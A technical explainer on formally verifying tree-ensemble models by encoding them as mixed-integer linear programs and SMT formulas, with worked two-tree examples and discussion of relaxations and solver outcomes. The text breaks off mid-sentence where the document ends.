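# Encoding Decision-Tree Ensembles as MILP and SMT Constraints to Verify Robustness and Monotonicity

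## Tree ensembles, constraint solvers and the search for a counterexample

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that adds or averages the outputs of many decision trees. The two common kinds are random forests and gradient-boosted trees. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes them as routinely used in many applications, especially in finance, because they make tabular data easy to model. Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning about a model's structure to decide whether the model has a stated property for every input it could receive. Testing evaluates the model on only a finite sample of inputs.

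A model can score well on a test sample and still violate monotonicity. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) uses records of 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake to train a gradient-boosted model that predicts where liquefied ground would slide sideways. The model classified 82.5% of the test sites correctly, but a solver found a site description for which increasing the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowered the predicted risk.

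To check whether a property holds, one rewrites the trained model as a list of constraints, adds a constraint under which the property fails, and gives the list to a general-purpose solver. Most of this work uses one of two kinds of solver. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) pioneered the translation into mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), while Kumar's study uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). Both methods work because a tree's output changes only at a finite number of thresholds.

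### Trees, raw scores and classes

A decision tree is a flowchart of threshold tests. Each internal node compares one feature of the input with a fixed number, for example "x < 2", and the result determines which branch the input follows. Each leaf holds a constant, which the tree outputs for any input that reaches that leaf. Some trees instead test a weighted combination of several features, but Kantchelian and colleagues note that ensembles seldom use them, partly because building them takes a lot of computation.

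Ensembles are a remedy for the tendency of single trees to overfit, or follow their training data so closely that they do worse on new data. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2019), in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles*, define a random forest as the arithmetic mean of B trees, each trained on a random subset of the training data. Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, each compensating for the errors of those before it, and adds their outputs. Boosted trees are usually shallower, often between 2 and 10 levels deep, and the model captures complexity by using more trees.

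For a verifier, these differences in training hardly matter. Once training is over, both models compute a sum:

f = t₁ + t₂ + … + t_B

Here t₁ to t_B are the values of the leaves that the input reaches in the B trees. A random forest divides their sum by B. Some libraries also add a fixed offset, the base score, which an encoding must include because omitting it shifts every output by the same amount.

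This sum is the raw score, and in a two-class problem its sign decides the class. A gradient-boosted classifier typically converts the raw score s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which increases with s and equals one half when s is 0. Constraints on the predicted class can therefore use the sign of the sum and leave out the exponential. Both solver families require this because they work with linear arithmetic. With more than two classes, the model computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

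### A two-tree example

Two small trees over two features, x and y, are enough to show every property in what follows.

- Tree 1 gives 1 if x is below 2. Otherwise it gives −2 if y is below 5, and 1 if not.
- Tree 2 gives 0.5 if x is below 3, and 3 otherwise.

The ensemble predicts class 1 when the raw score is at least 0, and class 0 otherwise. Kantchelian et al. and Kumar require a score strictly above 0 for the positive class, but no input to these two trees scores exactly 0, so both rules give the same predictions here. Tree 1 has three leaves and tree 2 has two, so there are six ways to pick one leaf from each.

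| Leaf of tree 1 | Leaf of tree 2 | Inputs that reach both | Raw score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (x < 2) | 0.5 (x < 3) | x < 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 (x < 2) | 3 (x ≥ 3) | none | – | – |
| −2 (x ≥ 2, y < 5) | 0.5 (x < 3) | 2 ≤ x < 3, y < 5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| −2 (x ≥ 2, y < 5) | 3 (x ≥ 3) | x ≥ 3, y < 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (x ≥ 2, y ≥ 5) | 0.5 (x < 3) | 2 ≤ x < 3, y ≥ 5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 (x ≥ 2, y ≥ 5) | 3 (x ≥ 3) | x ≥ 3, y ≥ 5 | 4 | 1 |

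The second row is impossible because x cannot be both below 2 and at least 3, so five combinations remain. When y is below 5, the score changes from 1.5 to −1.5 to 1 as x reaches 2 and then 3, so the class changes from 1 to 0 and back to 1. When y is at least 5, the scores over the same ranges of x are 1.5, 1.5 and 4, so the class is always 1.

### Why finitely many checks suffice

The features are real numbers, so there are uncountably many inputs, but the trees compare x only with 2 and 3, and y only with 5. These thresholds divide the plane into rectangular cells. Two inputs in the same cell give the same result in every comparison, so they follow the same path through every tree and receive the same raw score. Evaluating the model at one point per cell therefore gives its raw score for every input.

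*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) shows how to count the cells. If feature j has h_j distinct thresholds across all trees, these thresholds cut its axis into h_j + 1 intervals, and the number of cells is the product of h_j + 1 over all features. The example has (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6 cells but only five possible leaf combinations, because the two cells with x below 2 lead to the same pair of leaves.

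Naik and colleagues turn real-valued inputs into Boolean ones by giving each threshold a variable that is true when the feature lies below it. Each cell then corresponds to one pattern of true and false values, so the search covers a finite set of patterns instead of a continuous space. The example needs three variables, for x < 2, x < 3 and y < 5. Of their eight possible patterns, two are contradictory because x < 2 implies x < 3, and the other six correspond to the six cells.

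One can also start from the leaves. The inputs that reach a leaf form a box, and a choice of one leaf per tree is possible exactly when all the chosen boxes share at least one point. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, show that checking the boxes in pairs is enough, because if every pair overlaps, all of them share a common region. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, call a possible choice of leaves an output configuration.

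Listing all the possibilities works for small models. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani built a tool, VoTE, that goes through the trees one at a time and abandons a path as soon as its constraints contradict each other. They found it practical on low-dimensional data for up to 25 trees. The number of combinations grows quickly as trees are added. Kumar's model has 100 trees with 2,380 leaves in total, which allows up to about 10¹³⁷ ways to pick one leaf per tree. Almost all of these are impossible. A binary tree has one fewer split than it has leaves, so the model has 2,280 splits, which divide its four-feature input space into at most 571⁴ cells, or about 10¹¹. Four features is very few, though, and 30 features with 20 thresholds each already give more than 10³⁹ cells.

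The list of constraints grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. It needs roughly one item per split and one per leaf, so doubling the number of trees about doubles its length. The constraints still cover every combination implicitly, and the solver has to rule out huge groups of them at once.

### What a MILP solver does

A linear program maximizes or minimizes a linear expression, such as u + v, subject to linear inequalities. Solvers handle very large linear programs well, and some algorithms solve them in polynomial time. A mixed-integer linear program also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. This makes the problem much harder in general, but it allows the program to express choices. For example, a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can record whether an input lies below a threshold, or whether it reaches a particular leaf.

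Lecture slides from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia (UPC) use a small problem to show the difficulty of requiring whole-number solutions. The problem is to maximise u + v subject to −2u + 2v ≥ 1 and −8u + 10v ≤ 13, with u and v whole numbers of at least 0. The best solution is u = 1, v = 2, for a total of 3. Without the whole-number requirement, the optimum is u = 4, v = 4.5, for a total of 8.5. Rounding v gives (4, 4) or (4, 5), neither of which satisfies both inequalities.

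Dropping the whole-number requirement gives the LP relaxation. Its optimum, 8.5, is a poor answer to the original problem but a valid bound, since no whole-number solution can exceed it. Branch-and-bound uses this bound and is, according to Vitercik's *Integer programming solvers* (2024), the primary algorithm in the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi. Since v must be a whole number, the solver splits the problem into two branches, v ≤ 4 and v ≥ 5. No point with v ≥ 5 satisfies the constraints, so the solver discards that branch. In the other branch, the relaxation gives 7.5. Further splits lower the bound through 6.7, 5.5, 4.9 and 3.5 to 3, where the relaxed solution is the whole-number point (1, 2) and the search ends. In larger problems, the solver also drops any branch whose bound is no better than a solution it already has.

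Practical solvers do more than this. Slides from Gurobi (2017) list a preliminary step that shrinks the problem, extra inequalities that cut off fractional solutions ("cutting planes"), and heuristics that look for whole-number solutions early.

For a tree ensemble, the natural objective is the raw score. To find out whether any input in a region receives class 0, the solver minimises the score over that region. It can often stop before finding the exact minimum, because a single input with a negative score proves that some input receives class 0, and a lower bound of 0 or more proves that none does. In the two-tree example, the minimum over the whole plane is −1.5.

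### What an SMT solver does

SMT solvers come from logic and extend solvers for propositional satisfiability (SAT), the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that a formula is true. A SAT solver tentatively sets a variable, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. It can't do arithmetic, so it treats "x < 2" and "x < 3" as two unrelated true-or-false variables.

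An SMT solver pairs a SAT solver with a procedure that checks arithmetic. De Moura and Bjørner (2011) illustrate the exchange between them in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* with a formula that requires both a < 3 and (a ≥ 3 or a ≥ 5). The SAT solver replaces a ≥ 3 and a ≥ 5 with the Boolean variables p₁ and p₂, so a < 3 becomes "not p₁". It then satisfies the Boolean formula by making p₁ false and p₂ true. The arithmetic procedure rejects this assignment because no number is both below 3 and at least 5, and it returns the clause "p₁ or not p₂", which the SAT solver adds to the formula. No assignment satisfies the extended formula, so the original formula has no solution. The exchange always ends because a formula contains finitely many comparisons, which can produce only finitely many such clauses.

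The same thing happens when the solver searches the two trees for an input with x < 2 and a raw score of at least 4. Tree 1 gives 1 for such an input, so tree 2 must give 3, which requires "x < 3" to be false. The logical constraints alone allow this, but the arithmetic procedure supplies the clause that x < 2 implies x < 3. This eliminates the impossible second row of the table, and the solver finds that no such input exists. In a large ensemble, one such clause can eliminate an enormous number of leaf combinations, since it applies to every tree that uses either threshold.

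The basic SMT question has a yes-or-no answer, while a MILP solver finds the best value of an objective. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) therefore encode their existence questions for both kinds of solver and their search for the largest violation as a MILP.

### Turning "for all" into "there exists"

MILP and SMT solvers both search for a solution to a set of constraints. To check that a property P holds for every input, the verifier therefore searches for an input that violates it. It adds the negation of P to the encoded model and runs the solver. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, P holds for every input.

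One of Kumar's requirements was that the earthquake model should never predict spreading at sites with groundwater deeper than 5 metres. Any site with groundwater deeper than 5 metres and a raw score above 0 satisfies the negated requirement. The solver found one with groundwater at 5.001 metres and a raw score of 0.065, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 52%.

For the two-tree model, the negation of the claim "every input with y below 5 gets class 1" is that some input has y < 5 and a negative raw score. The point x = 2.5, y = 4 has a score of −1.5, so the claim is false.

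The claim "every input with x below 2 or at least 3 gets class 1" is true, but a quick lower bound described by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani can't prove it. The bound takes the smallest leaf value of each tree separately and adds them up. The allowed inputs can reach the −2 leaf of tree 1 (with x at least 3 and y below 5) and the 0.5 leaf of tree 2 (with x below 2), so the bound is −1.5, which leaves the claim undecided. But no allowed input reaches both leaves at once. The remaining combinations score 1.5, 1 and 4, so an exact solver that tracks x across both trees proves the claim.

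Properties that compare inputs are encoded the same way, with one copy of the model for each input. To check that changing only a given feature never changes the class, the solver searches for two inputs that differ only in that feature and receive different classes. Chandra and colleagues use three copies to look for glitches, where the output rises and then falls, or falls and then rises, over a small range of one feature.

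### Counterexample, proof or timeout

When the solver finds a solution, it returns specific feature values. Anyone can check these by running the original model on them, without trusting the solver or the encoding. Kumar did this for every counterexample and confirmed that the raw scores agreed.

When the solver shows that no solution exists, it proves the property for exactly the inputs that the constraints allow. Kumar's proofs apply to a box of feature values that contains 7,289 of the 7,291 recorded sites, and not to ground conditions outside it. A proof is harder to check than a counterexample because there is no single input to run. It also applies to the software only if the formula matches the software. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, call a method sound if every property it establishes is true of the actual program. They warn that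 some tools are sound only for an idealised version, such as one that computes with real numbers where the program uses rounded ones.

The remaining outcome is a timeout, which leaves a yes-or-no question undecided. A timeout is not even weak evidence of safety, because the solver may not have reached the part of the space where the counterexample lies. Chandra and colleagues saw all three outcomes on a single model when they ran the MILP solver Gurobi once for each of 76 features, with a limit of 5,000 seconds. Gurobi found a glitch in 68 features, proved that 7 had none above the chosen size, and ran out of time on one.

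An optimisation query that times out can still produce a counterexample or a proof. Gurobi keeps the best solution it has found so far, and in several of Chandra and colleagues' searches for the largest glitch in a model, it hit the time limit but still returned a glitch. That glitch is a counterexample to the claim that the model has none, though a larger one may exist. The search algorithm of Devos and colleagues maintains upper and lower bounds on the ensemble's output while it runs. If the upper bound on the raw score over a region drops below 0, no input in that region can receive class 1, even if the search has not yet found the exact maximum.

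## Writing the ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program

Kantchelian and colleagues wrote their encoding to find the smallest change to an input that flips its class. Most of the encoding only describes the trees, so it works just as well for other properties. It has two groups of variables. Threshold variables identify the cell that contains the input, and leaf variables identify the leaf that each tree returns.

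### From splits to linear constraints

Each distinct threshold on a feature gets one binary variable p, which equals 1 when the feature lies below that threshold. Trees that use the same split share its variable, so every tree receives the same input. A binary feature needs only one variable, even if training produced several thresholds between 0 and 1 for it.

The variables of one feature depend on each other, since x < 2 implies x < 3. If a feature has thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_K, the program includes the ordering chain

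p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K

K − 1 inequalities between neighbouring thresholds are enough, because together they extend the implication to all higher thresholds. They allow only patterns with a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s, one for each interval between thresholds.

Each leaf gets a variable l that should equal 1 when the input reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. Within a tree, the leaf variables must sum to 1. Each split then adds two inequalities:

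(sum of l over the leaves on the true side) ≤ p ≤ 1 − (sum of l over the leaves on the false side)

If p is 0, the left inequality sets every leaf variable on the true side to 0, and if p is 1, the right inequality does the same on the false side. At the root, the two sums add up to 1, so both inequalities become equations, and Kantchelian and colleagues write them that way. Equations would be wrong further down because when an input never reaches a split, the sums on both sides of that split are 0, and p would have to be both 0 and 1.

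The raw score is the sum of each leaf's value times its leaf variable. The values are constants, so this sum is linear even though a tree is not a linear function of its input. A condition on the predicted class becomes one linear inequality.

### The two-tree example in full

In the example, let p₂ and p₃ stand for x < 2 and x < 3, and q₅ for y < 5. The leaves of tree 1 are l₁ (value 1, x < 2), l₂ (value −2) and l₃ (value 1, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 5). Those of tree 2 are l₄ (value 0.5) and l₅ (value 3). The program that looks for the lowest score is:

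| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Objective | minimise l₁ − 2l₂ + l₃ + 0.5l₄ + 3l₅ |
| Ordering chain | p₂ ≤ p₃ |
| One leaf per tree | l₁ + l₂ + l₃ = 1 and l₄ + l₅ = 1 |
| Root of tree 1, x < 2 | l₁ = p₂ = 1 − (l₂ + l₃) |
| Lower split of tree 1, y < 5 | l₂ ≤ q₅ ≤ 1 − l₃ |
| Root of tree 2, x < 3 | l₄ = p₃ = 1 − l₅ |
| Ranges | p₂, p₃, q₅ are 0 or 1; every l lies between 0 and 1 |

The optimum is p₂ = 0, p₃ = 1, q₅ = 1. In tree 1, the root gives l₁ = 0 and the lower split gives l₃ = 0, so l₂ must be 1. Tree 2 gives l₄ = 1. The score is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. The threshold variables describe the cell with x from 2 up to 3 and y below 5.

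The ordering chain is a single line here, but the program is wrong without it. Suppose we want the maximum score when y is below 5, so q₅ = 1. The correct answer is 1.5. Without the chain, the solver can set p₂ = 1 and p₃ = 0, which would require x to be both below 2 and at least 3. Tree 1 then returns 1, tree 2 returns 3, and the solver reports a score of 4. Every remaining constraint holds, because each tree's constraints involve only its own splits and neither tree tests both thresholds on x.

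Removing a constraint can only add solutions. Without the chain, a solver could therefore report counterexamples that correspond to no input, but if it found no solution, the property would still hold.

### Why only the threshold variables must be whole numbers

The leaf variables in the table may take any value between 0 and 1, but they always equal 0 or 1 when the threshold variables are integers. At each split on the way down from a tree's root, the threshold variable p forces all the leaf variables on one side to 0. Only one leaf remains at the bottom, and its variable must equal 1 because the tree's leaf variables sum to 1.

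Kantchelian and colleagues leave these variables continuous on purpose. With fewer whole-number variables, branch-and-bound has fewer candidates for its next split.

The saving is large because there are usually many more leaves than thresholds. In *Optimization of Tree Ensembles*, Mišić (2017) trained random forests to predict red wine quality from 11 chemical measurements. The program had 1,370 threshold variables and 3,246 leaf variables with 10 trees, and 3,981 threshold variables and 162,936 leaf variables with 500 trees. The number of leaves grew fiftyfold but the number of thresholds grew less than threefold, because later trees often reuse thresholds from earlier ones.

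The program has at most one threshold variable per split and exactly one leaf variable per leaf. It has one equation per tree, two inequalities per split, and fewer chain inequalities than there are thresholds. The two-tree example has 3 threshold variables, 5 leaf variables and 9 constraints (counting each root's pair of equations as two). Kumar's earthquake model would need at most 2,280 threshold variables and 6,936 constraints before the property is added. That is a small program for a commercial solver, though its size is a poor predictor of how long it takes to solve.

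### Getting back to feature values

For many queries, the solver does not have to compute a value of x. It returns a pattern such as p₂ = 0 and p₃ = 1, which any x from 2 up to 3 satisfies. The distance from a given input also depends only on the chosen intervals, so a weighted sum of threshold variables can express it.

Some properties do need the value itself, for example a rule that x + y stays below 6. If x ranges from 0 to 10, one can add x to the program as a continuous variable with the constraints

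2(1 − p₂) ≤ x ≤ 10 − 8p₂ and 3(1 − p₃) ≤ x ≤ 10 − 7p₃

The first pair of constraints confines x to the range from 0 to 2 when p₂ is 1 and from 2 to 10 when p₂ is 0. (Both ranges include the threshold itself, an issue related to strict inequalities and solver tolerances.) The ordering chain tightens the LP relaxation, although the constraints on x already exclude "x below 2 and at least 3" when p₂ and p₃ are whole numbers. When maximizing the score with y below 5, the relaxation with the chain gives 1.5, which is exact. With only the constraints on x, it gives 3.625, by setting p₂ to 7/8 and p₃ to 0 at x = 3.

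One can also tie x to the leaves without threshold variables. Biggs and Perakis (2023), in *Tightness of prescriptive tree-based mixed-integer optimization formulations*, use the lower and upper limits of each leaf's box. For tree 2 of the example, this gives 3l₅ ≤ x ≤ 3l₄ + 10l₅. If l₅ is 1, x must lie between 3 and 10, and if l₄ is 1, between 0 and 3. Each tree needs only two such inequalities per feature, but the leaf variables must then be whole numbers.

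Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, build the value of x out of the segments between thresholds. In the example,

x = 2μ₀ + 1μ₁ + 7μ₂, with 1 ≥ μ₀ ≥ μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ 0

Each μ is the filled fraction of a segment, so x = 2.5 corresponds to μ₀ = 1, μ₁ = 0.5 and μ₂ = 0. An input that goes left at threshold 2 must have μ₁ = 0, and one that goes right must have μ₀ = 1 and μ₁ at least slightly above 0. All the μ are continuous. Numeric features require only one binary variable per level of each tree, which records whether the input turns left or right there. A full tree of depth 8 has 255 splits but needs only 8 of these variables. But trees can't share them as they share thresholds, so an ensemble of many trees with few distinct thresholds may still need fewer variables in the 2016 encoding.

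A shorter encoding would use one integer variable per feature, giving the index of the interval in which x lies. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) does this with constraint programming, where the solver keeps a list of possible values for each variable and handles "if this leaf, then interval 4 or lower" directly. A MILP would need a large constant to express that implication. In the paper's search for the nearest input of another class, constraint programming did best overall, and MILP stayed competitive when features had a moderate number of thresholds.

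Mišić points out that threshold variables also suit branch-and-bound better than variables that each stand for one interval. Suppose a feature has 20 thresholds, and so 21 intervals. Branching on the tenth threshold leaves 10 intervals on one side and 11 on the other, while branching on a single interval leaves 1 and 20.

### Or, minimum, absolute value and sign

Linear constraints all have to hold at once, so they can't directly express "this or that". For yes-or-no variables the remedy is simple. The claim from the first section, that every input with x below 2 or at least 3 gets class 1, restricts the inputs to those with

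p₂ + (1 − p₃) ≥ 1

With this constraint added, the LP relaxation of the two-tree program has a minimum of 1, so the solver proves the claim without branching. Kantchelian and colleagues use a similar sum for a categorical feature encoded as K yes-or-no columns, exactly one of which is 1. If p is 1 for each column that equals 0, the p's must add up to K − 1.

Conditions on scores or feature values need an extra binary variable d and a constant M, usually called "big-M", that is at least as large as the absolute value of any score or feature value. In the table, a, b and z are binary variables, A and B are linear expressions, and ε is a small positive margin.

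| Condition | Linear constraints |
|---|---|
| z = (a and b) | z ≤ a, z ≤ b, z ≥ a + b − 1 |
| z = (a or b) | z ≥ a, z ≥ b, z ≤ a + b |
| A ≤ 0 or B ≤ 0 | A ≤ Md, B ≤ M(1 − d) |
| z = 1 if A ≥ 0, z = 0 if A < 0 | −M(1 − z) ≤ A ≤ Mz − ε(1 − z) |
| m = minimum of A and B | m ≤ A, m ≤ B, m ≥ A − 2Md, m ≥ B − 2M(1 − d) |
| r = absolute value of A | r ≥ A, r ≥ −A, r ≤ A + 2Md, r ≤ −A + 2M(1 − d) |

In the row for the minimum, d = 0 gives m ≥ A, which combines with m ≤ A to make m = A. The lower bound from B is then too loose to have any effect. When d = 1, A and B swap roles. Often half of a row's constraints are enough. If the solver is maximising m, m ≤ A and m ≤ B suffice without d, because maximising m already raises it to the smaller of A and B. An absolute value that the solver minimises does not need d either. Requiring two scores to differ by at least some amount does need d, because either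 score may be the larger.

The constant M should be as small as possible. In the two-tree example, no score exceeds 4, the sum of the largest leaf values. With M = 4 in the sign test, an input that scores 4 must have z = 1 even in the relaxation. With M = 1,000, z can be as low as about 0.004, so the relaxation treats a clearly positive score as almost negative and the solver has to branch to correct this.

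Encoding the trees themselves with large constants has the same drawback. Biggs and Perakis examine such an encoding for a single tree that tests w ≤ 5 and then w ≤ 2, with w between 0 and 10 and M = 15. Its relaxation allows w = 0 while putting two thirds of the weight on the leaf for w above 5. They found that no choice of M removes the problem. For this reason, Kantchelian and colleagues encoded the trees without large constants, which are needed only for the property, if at all.

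Balas's formulation expresses "or" without large constants. It gives each alternative its own copy of the variables, scales each copy by the yes-or-no variable that selects it, and adds the copies together. Its relaxation is the smallest convex region that contains both alternatives, so it is as tight as a linear description can be, but it needs twice as many variables. Conforti, Di Summa and Faenza (2017), in *Balas formulation for the union of polytopes is optimal*, proved that for some pairs of regions, any description this tight with a reasonable number of inequalities needs extra variables at least in proportion to the dimension. Because leaves are boxes, Biggs and Perakis could start from Balas's formulation and eliminate the copies, which left two inequalities per feature.

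### Tight and loose versions of the same program

Two programs can have the same integer solutions but very different relaxations, and the one with the tighter relaxation is usually faster to solve.

Mišić's leaf-selection formulation comes from optimisation rather than verification. It finds the feature values with the highest prediction, such as the compound that a forest predicts to be most active against a disease target, by picking one leaf per tree to maximise the total value. For numeric features, its constraints are equivalent to those of Kantchelian and colleagues, with the same ordering chain and continuous leaf variables. For a categorical feature, it has one variable per category, exactly one of which equals 1. A split on a set of categories replaces p with the sum of those categories' variables.

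Mišić compared this with a more obvious translation that treats each leaf separately. Each leaf variable is the "and" of all the conditions on the path to the leaf, written as in the table above. This translation omits the constraint that each tree's leaf variables sum to 1 because whole-number solutions satisfy it anyway, but fractional solutions can violate it. If every threshold variable is ½, every leaf variable can also be ½, and a tree with 300 leaves then returns half the sum of all 300 leaf values. Mišić proved that the leaf-selection relaxation is never looser than this one, and measured the difference on forests of 500 trees. The gap is the percentage by which the relaxation's maximum exceeds the true maximum.

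| Prediction target | Features | Yes-or-no variables | Leaf variables | Gap, leaf selection | Gap, leaf by leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility of a compound | 228 | 9,646 | 159,639 | 0.0% | 501% |
| Permeability of a compound | 1,069 | 2,138 | 30,443 | 0.0% | 610% |
| Quality of red wine | 11 | 3,981 | 162,936 | 4.5% | 12,032% |
| Strength of concrete | 8 | 13,988 | 145,262 | 2.2% | 6,653% |

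With these gaps, the leaf-by-leaf program finished within half an hour in only 2 of 20 tests, while the leaf-selection program solved all 20. The small gaps are also promising for verification, but Mišić measured them while maximising one forest's prediction over all inputs, so they may not hold for queries that compare two inputs.

Even the leaf-selection relaxation has fractional corners. Biggs and Perakis show this with a tree that tests w ≤ 5 and then w ≤ 2. The relaxation can set both threshold variables to ½ and put weights of 0, ½ and ½ on the leaves for w ≤ 2, 2 < w ≤ 5 and w > 5. The variable for w ≤ 2 is then ½ although the leaf for w ≤ 2 has no weight. This mismatch does not affect the score of a single tree, which depends only on the leaf weights, but it can affect the score of an ensemble. Suppose the three leaves have values 0, 10 and 10, and a second tree gives 10 if w ≤ 2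 and 0 otherwise. Every real input scores 10, but the relaxation reaches 15, because the first tree still contributes 10 and the second contributes 5.

Biggs and Perakis propose two kinds of extra constraint, either of which brings the maximum back to 10. Their "elbow" constraints apply when one split lies below another on the same feature. They limit the weight of the leaf between the two thresholds to the difference of the two threshold variables, here ½ − ½ = 0. Their "expset" constraints apply to all the leaves in a tree that require w above 2, and limit their total weight to 1 minus the variable for w ≤ 2. They proved that with the expset constraints, the relaxation of an ensemble with one feature has no fractional corners, however many trees there are. This guarantee does not hold with several features.

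By contrast, the relaxation of their version without threshold variables is perfect for one tree with any number of features, but not for two trees together. In their example, one tree outputs 1 for w ≤ 1 and 4 for w > 1, and the other outputs 2 for w ≤ 2 and 3 for w > 2. At w = 1, the relaxation puts half of the second tree's weight on the leaf for w > 2 and reaches an average of 3.25, although the true average is at most 3 for w ≤ 2.

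Tightening adds constraints, but leaving some out at first can also speed up solving. Mišić's second approach starts with only part of the split constraints, solves the program, and follows the resulting threshold pattern down each tree to check for violated constraints. The solver adds any it finds and continues. For the 500-tree concrete forest, this cut the solving time from 847 seconds to 32. Mišić also drops all splits below a chosen depth, which gives an upper bound on the highest score. If that bound already answers the question, the program doesn't need the deeper splits.

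### Faster programs for two inputs

In the two-copy program for feature sensitivity, the threshold variables of each feature that must stay the same are equal in both copies. The first input must have a raw score f of at least δ, and the second a raw score f′ of at most −δ. The two copies are interchangeable, so no "or" is needed to cover the case where the second input has the higher score.

Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, started from this program, which had been slower than a pseudo-Boolean encoding of the same question. They define δ as the raw score that corresponds to a probability of 0.5 + g, where g is the required margin. Their experiments use gaps of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which must be raw scores because a probability cannot exceed 1. Reproducing the results therefore requires checking which scale each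 number is on.

Their first addition is a constraint for each leaf whose path tests none of the features that may vary. Both inputs satisfy the same tests on such a path, so either both reach the leaf or neither does, and the constraint sets the leaf's variable equal in the two copies. Varshney and colleagues prove that the original constraints already imply this equality. If one input reached the leaf and the other reached a different leaf of the same tree, their paths would separate at a split on a feature that must stay the same, and that split's threshold variable would have to be 1 in one copy and 0 in the other.

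That proof requires integer variables, so it doesn't hold in the relaxation. Suppose a tree tests two fixed features, one after the other, and both threshold variables equal ½ in both copies. The two leaves under the second split then share a weight of ½, and the constraints allow all of it to go to one leaf in the first copy and to the other leaf in the second. If these leaves are worth 4 and −4, the two scores differ by 4, although no permitted change to the input affects this tree. Setting the leaf variables equal across the copies removes these false differences, so the solver doesn't have to branch to eliminate them.

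The next constraint follows by subtraction. If f is at least δ and f′ is at most −δ, then f − f′ is at least 2δ, and all the leaves that no permitted change can affect cancel out. When only y may vary in the two-tree example, l₁, l₄ and l₅ drop out and this remains:

(−2l₂ + l₃) − (−2l₂′ + l₃′) ≥ 2δ

The left side can't exceed 3, so δ can be at most 1.5. The inputs x = 2.5, y = 6 and x = 2.5, y = 4 reach that limit with scores of 1.5 and −1.5, or probabilities of about 82% and 18%. In a large ensemble the sum shrinks far more. Varshney and colleagues report that a large fraction of leaves is usually unaffected, particularly when the varying feature appears only deep in the trees. The shorter sum gives the solver an explicit constraint that the difference must come from the remaining leaves.

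They also have the solver maximise f − f′. The solver only needs to find one suitable pair, but without an objective it has nothing to guide it from one relaxed solution to the next. Maximising the difference steers it towards pairs that satisfy the two score conditions, which are the hardest to meet. The objective doesn't change which pairs are allowed, and the solver can stop at the first one it finds. One can instead use an objective that favours realistic inputs.

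On two-class models, the complete program ran about eight times as fast on average as the 2016 encoding used directly. To find the source of the gain, Varshney and colleagues removed the two groups of constraints in turn. The constraints made the solver up to ten times as fast, but the equalities between leaf variables added little once the short sum was in place. This makes sense because the equalities mainly prevent unaffected leaves from supplying the difference, which the short sum already does. The comparison did not test the objective separately, so its share of the speed-up is unknown.

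The same program extends to more than two classes, where the model converts raw scores to probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the first input's class must be at least g times as probable as any other. The sum cancels from the ratio of two probabilities, so the raw score of that class must exceed each of the others by at least ln g, which is about 0.69 for g = 2. The second input gets the same conditions for a different class, and the program remains linear.

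## Writing the ensemble as an SMT or pseudo-Boolean formula

An SMT solver accepts "and", "or", "not" and "if … then … else" directly, so an SMT formula doesn't need the inequalities that encode them in a MILP. The features can stay real-valued variables, and the formula can have the same branching structure as the trees. A pseudo-Boolean formula has only yes-or-no variables and integer coefficients, so it is much more like the MILP of the previous section.

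### Each tree as a nested if-then-else

Kumar translates a tree with a short recursive function. For a leaf, the function returns the leaf's value. For a split, it returns If(feature < threshold, A, B), where A and B are the results of applying the function to the two branches. The two-tree example becomes:

- t₁ = If(x < 2, 1, If(y < 5, −2, 1))
- t₂ = If(x < 3, 0.5, 3)
- f = t₁ + t₂

These three lines are the whole model. The formula declares no threshold variables because the solver treats each distinct comparison as a yes-or-no variable. It also has no ordering chain, since the arithmetic procedure works out that x < 2 implies x < 3. A query adds conditions such as y < 5 and f < 0.

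These conditionals return numbers, which a SAT solver can't handle. A common fix is to replace each conditional If(c, a, b) with a new variable v and add the constraints "c implies v = a" and "not c implies v = b".

Kumar also uses the same function to encode explainable boosting machines, which add up scores from one lookup table per feature and a few tables for pairs of features. Each single-feature table becomes a chain of conditionals, one per entry. Merging neighbouring entries with equal scores reduced these tables from 4,043 entries to about 2,900 conditionals, but the six two-feature tables still needed about 23,400.

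### Each path as an implication

One can also give each tree a real variable w for its output and write one implication per path from the root to a leaf:

- x < 2 implies w₁ = 1
- x ≥ 2 and y < 5 implies w₁ = −2
- x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 5 implies w₁ = 1
- x < 3 implies w₂ = 0.5
- x ≥ 3 implies w₂ = 3

The equation f = w₁ + w₂ completes the model. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) instead writes each tree as a choice between its paths. Tree 2 becomes "(x < 3 and w₂ = 0.5) or (x ≥ 3 and w₂ = 3)". The two versions are equivalent because every input satisfies the conditions of exactly one path in each tree.

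Listing the paths separately repeats the tests near the root many times. A full tree of depth 8 has 256 paths with 8 tests each, or 2,048 comparisons. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, avoid most of this repetition by nesting the choices. Tree 1 becomes

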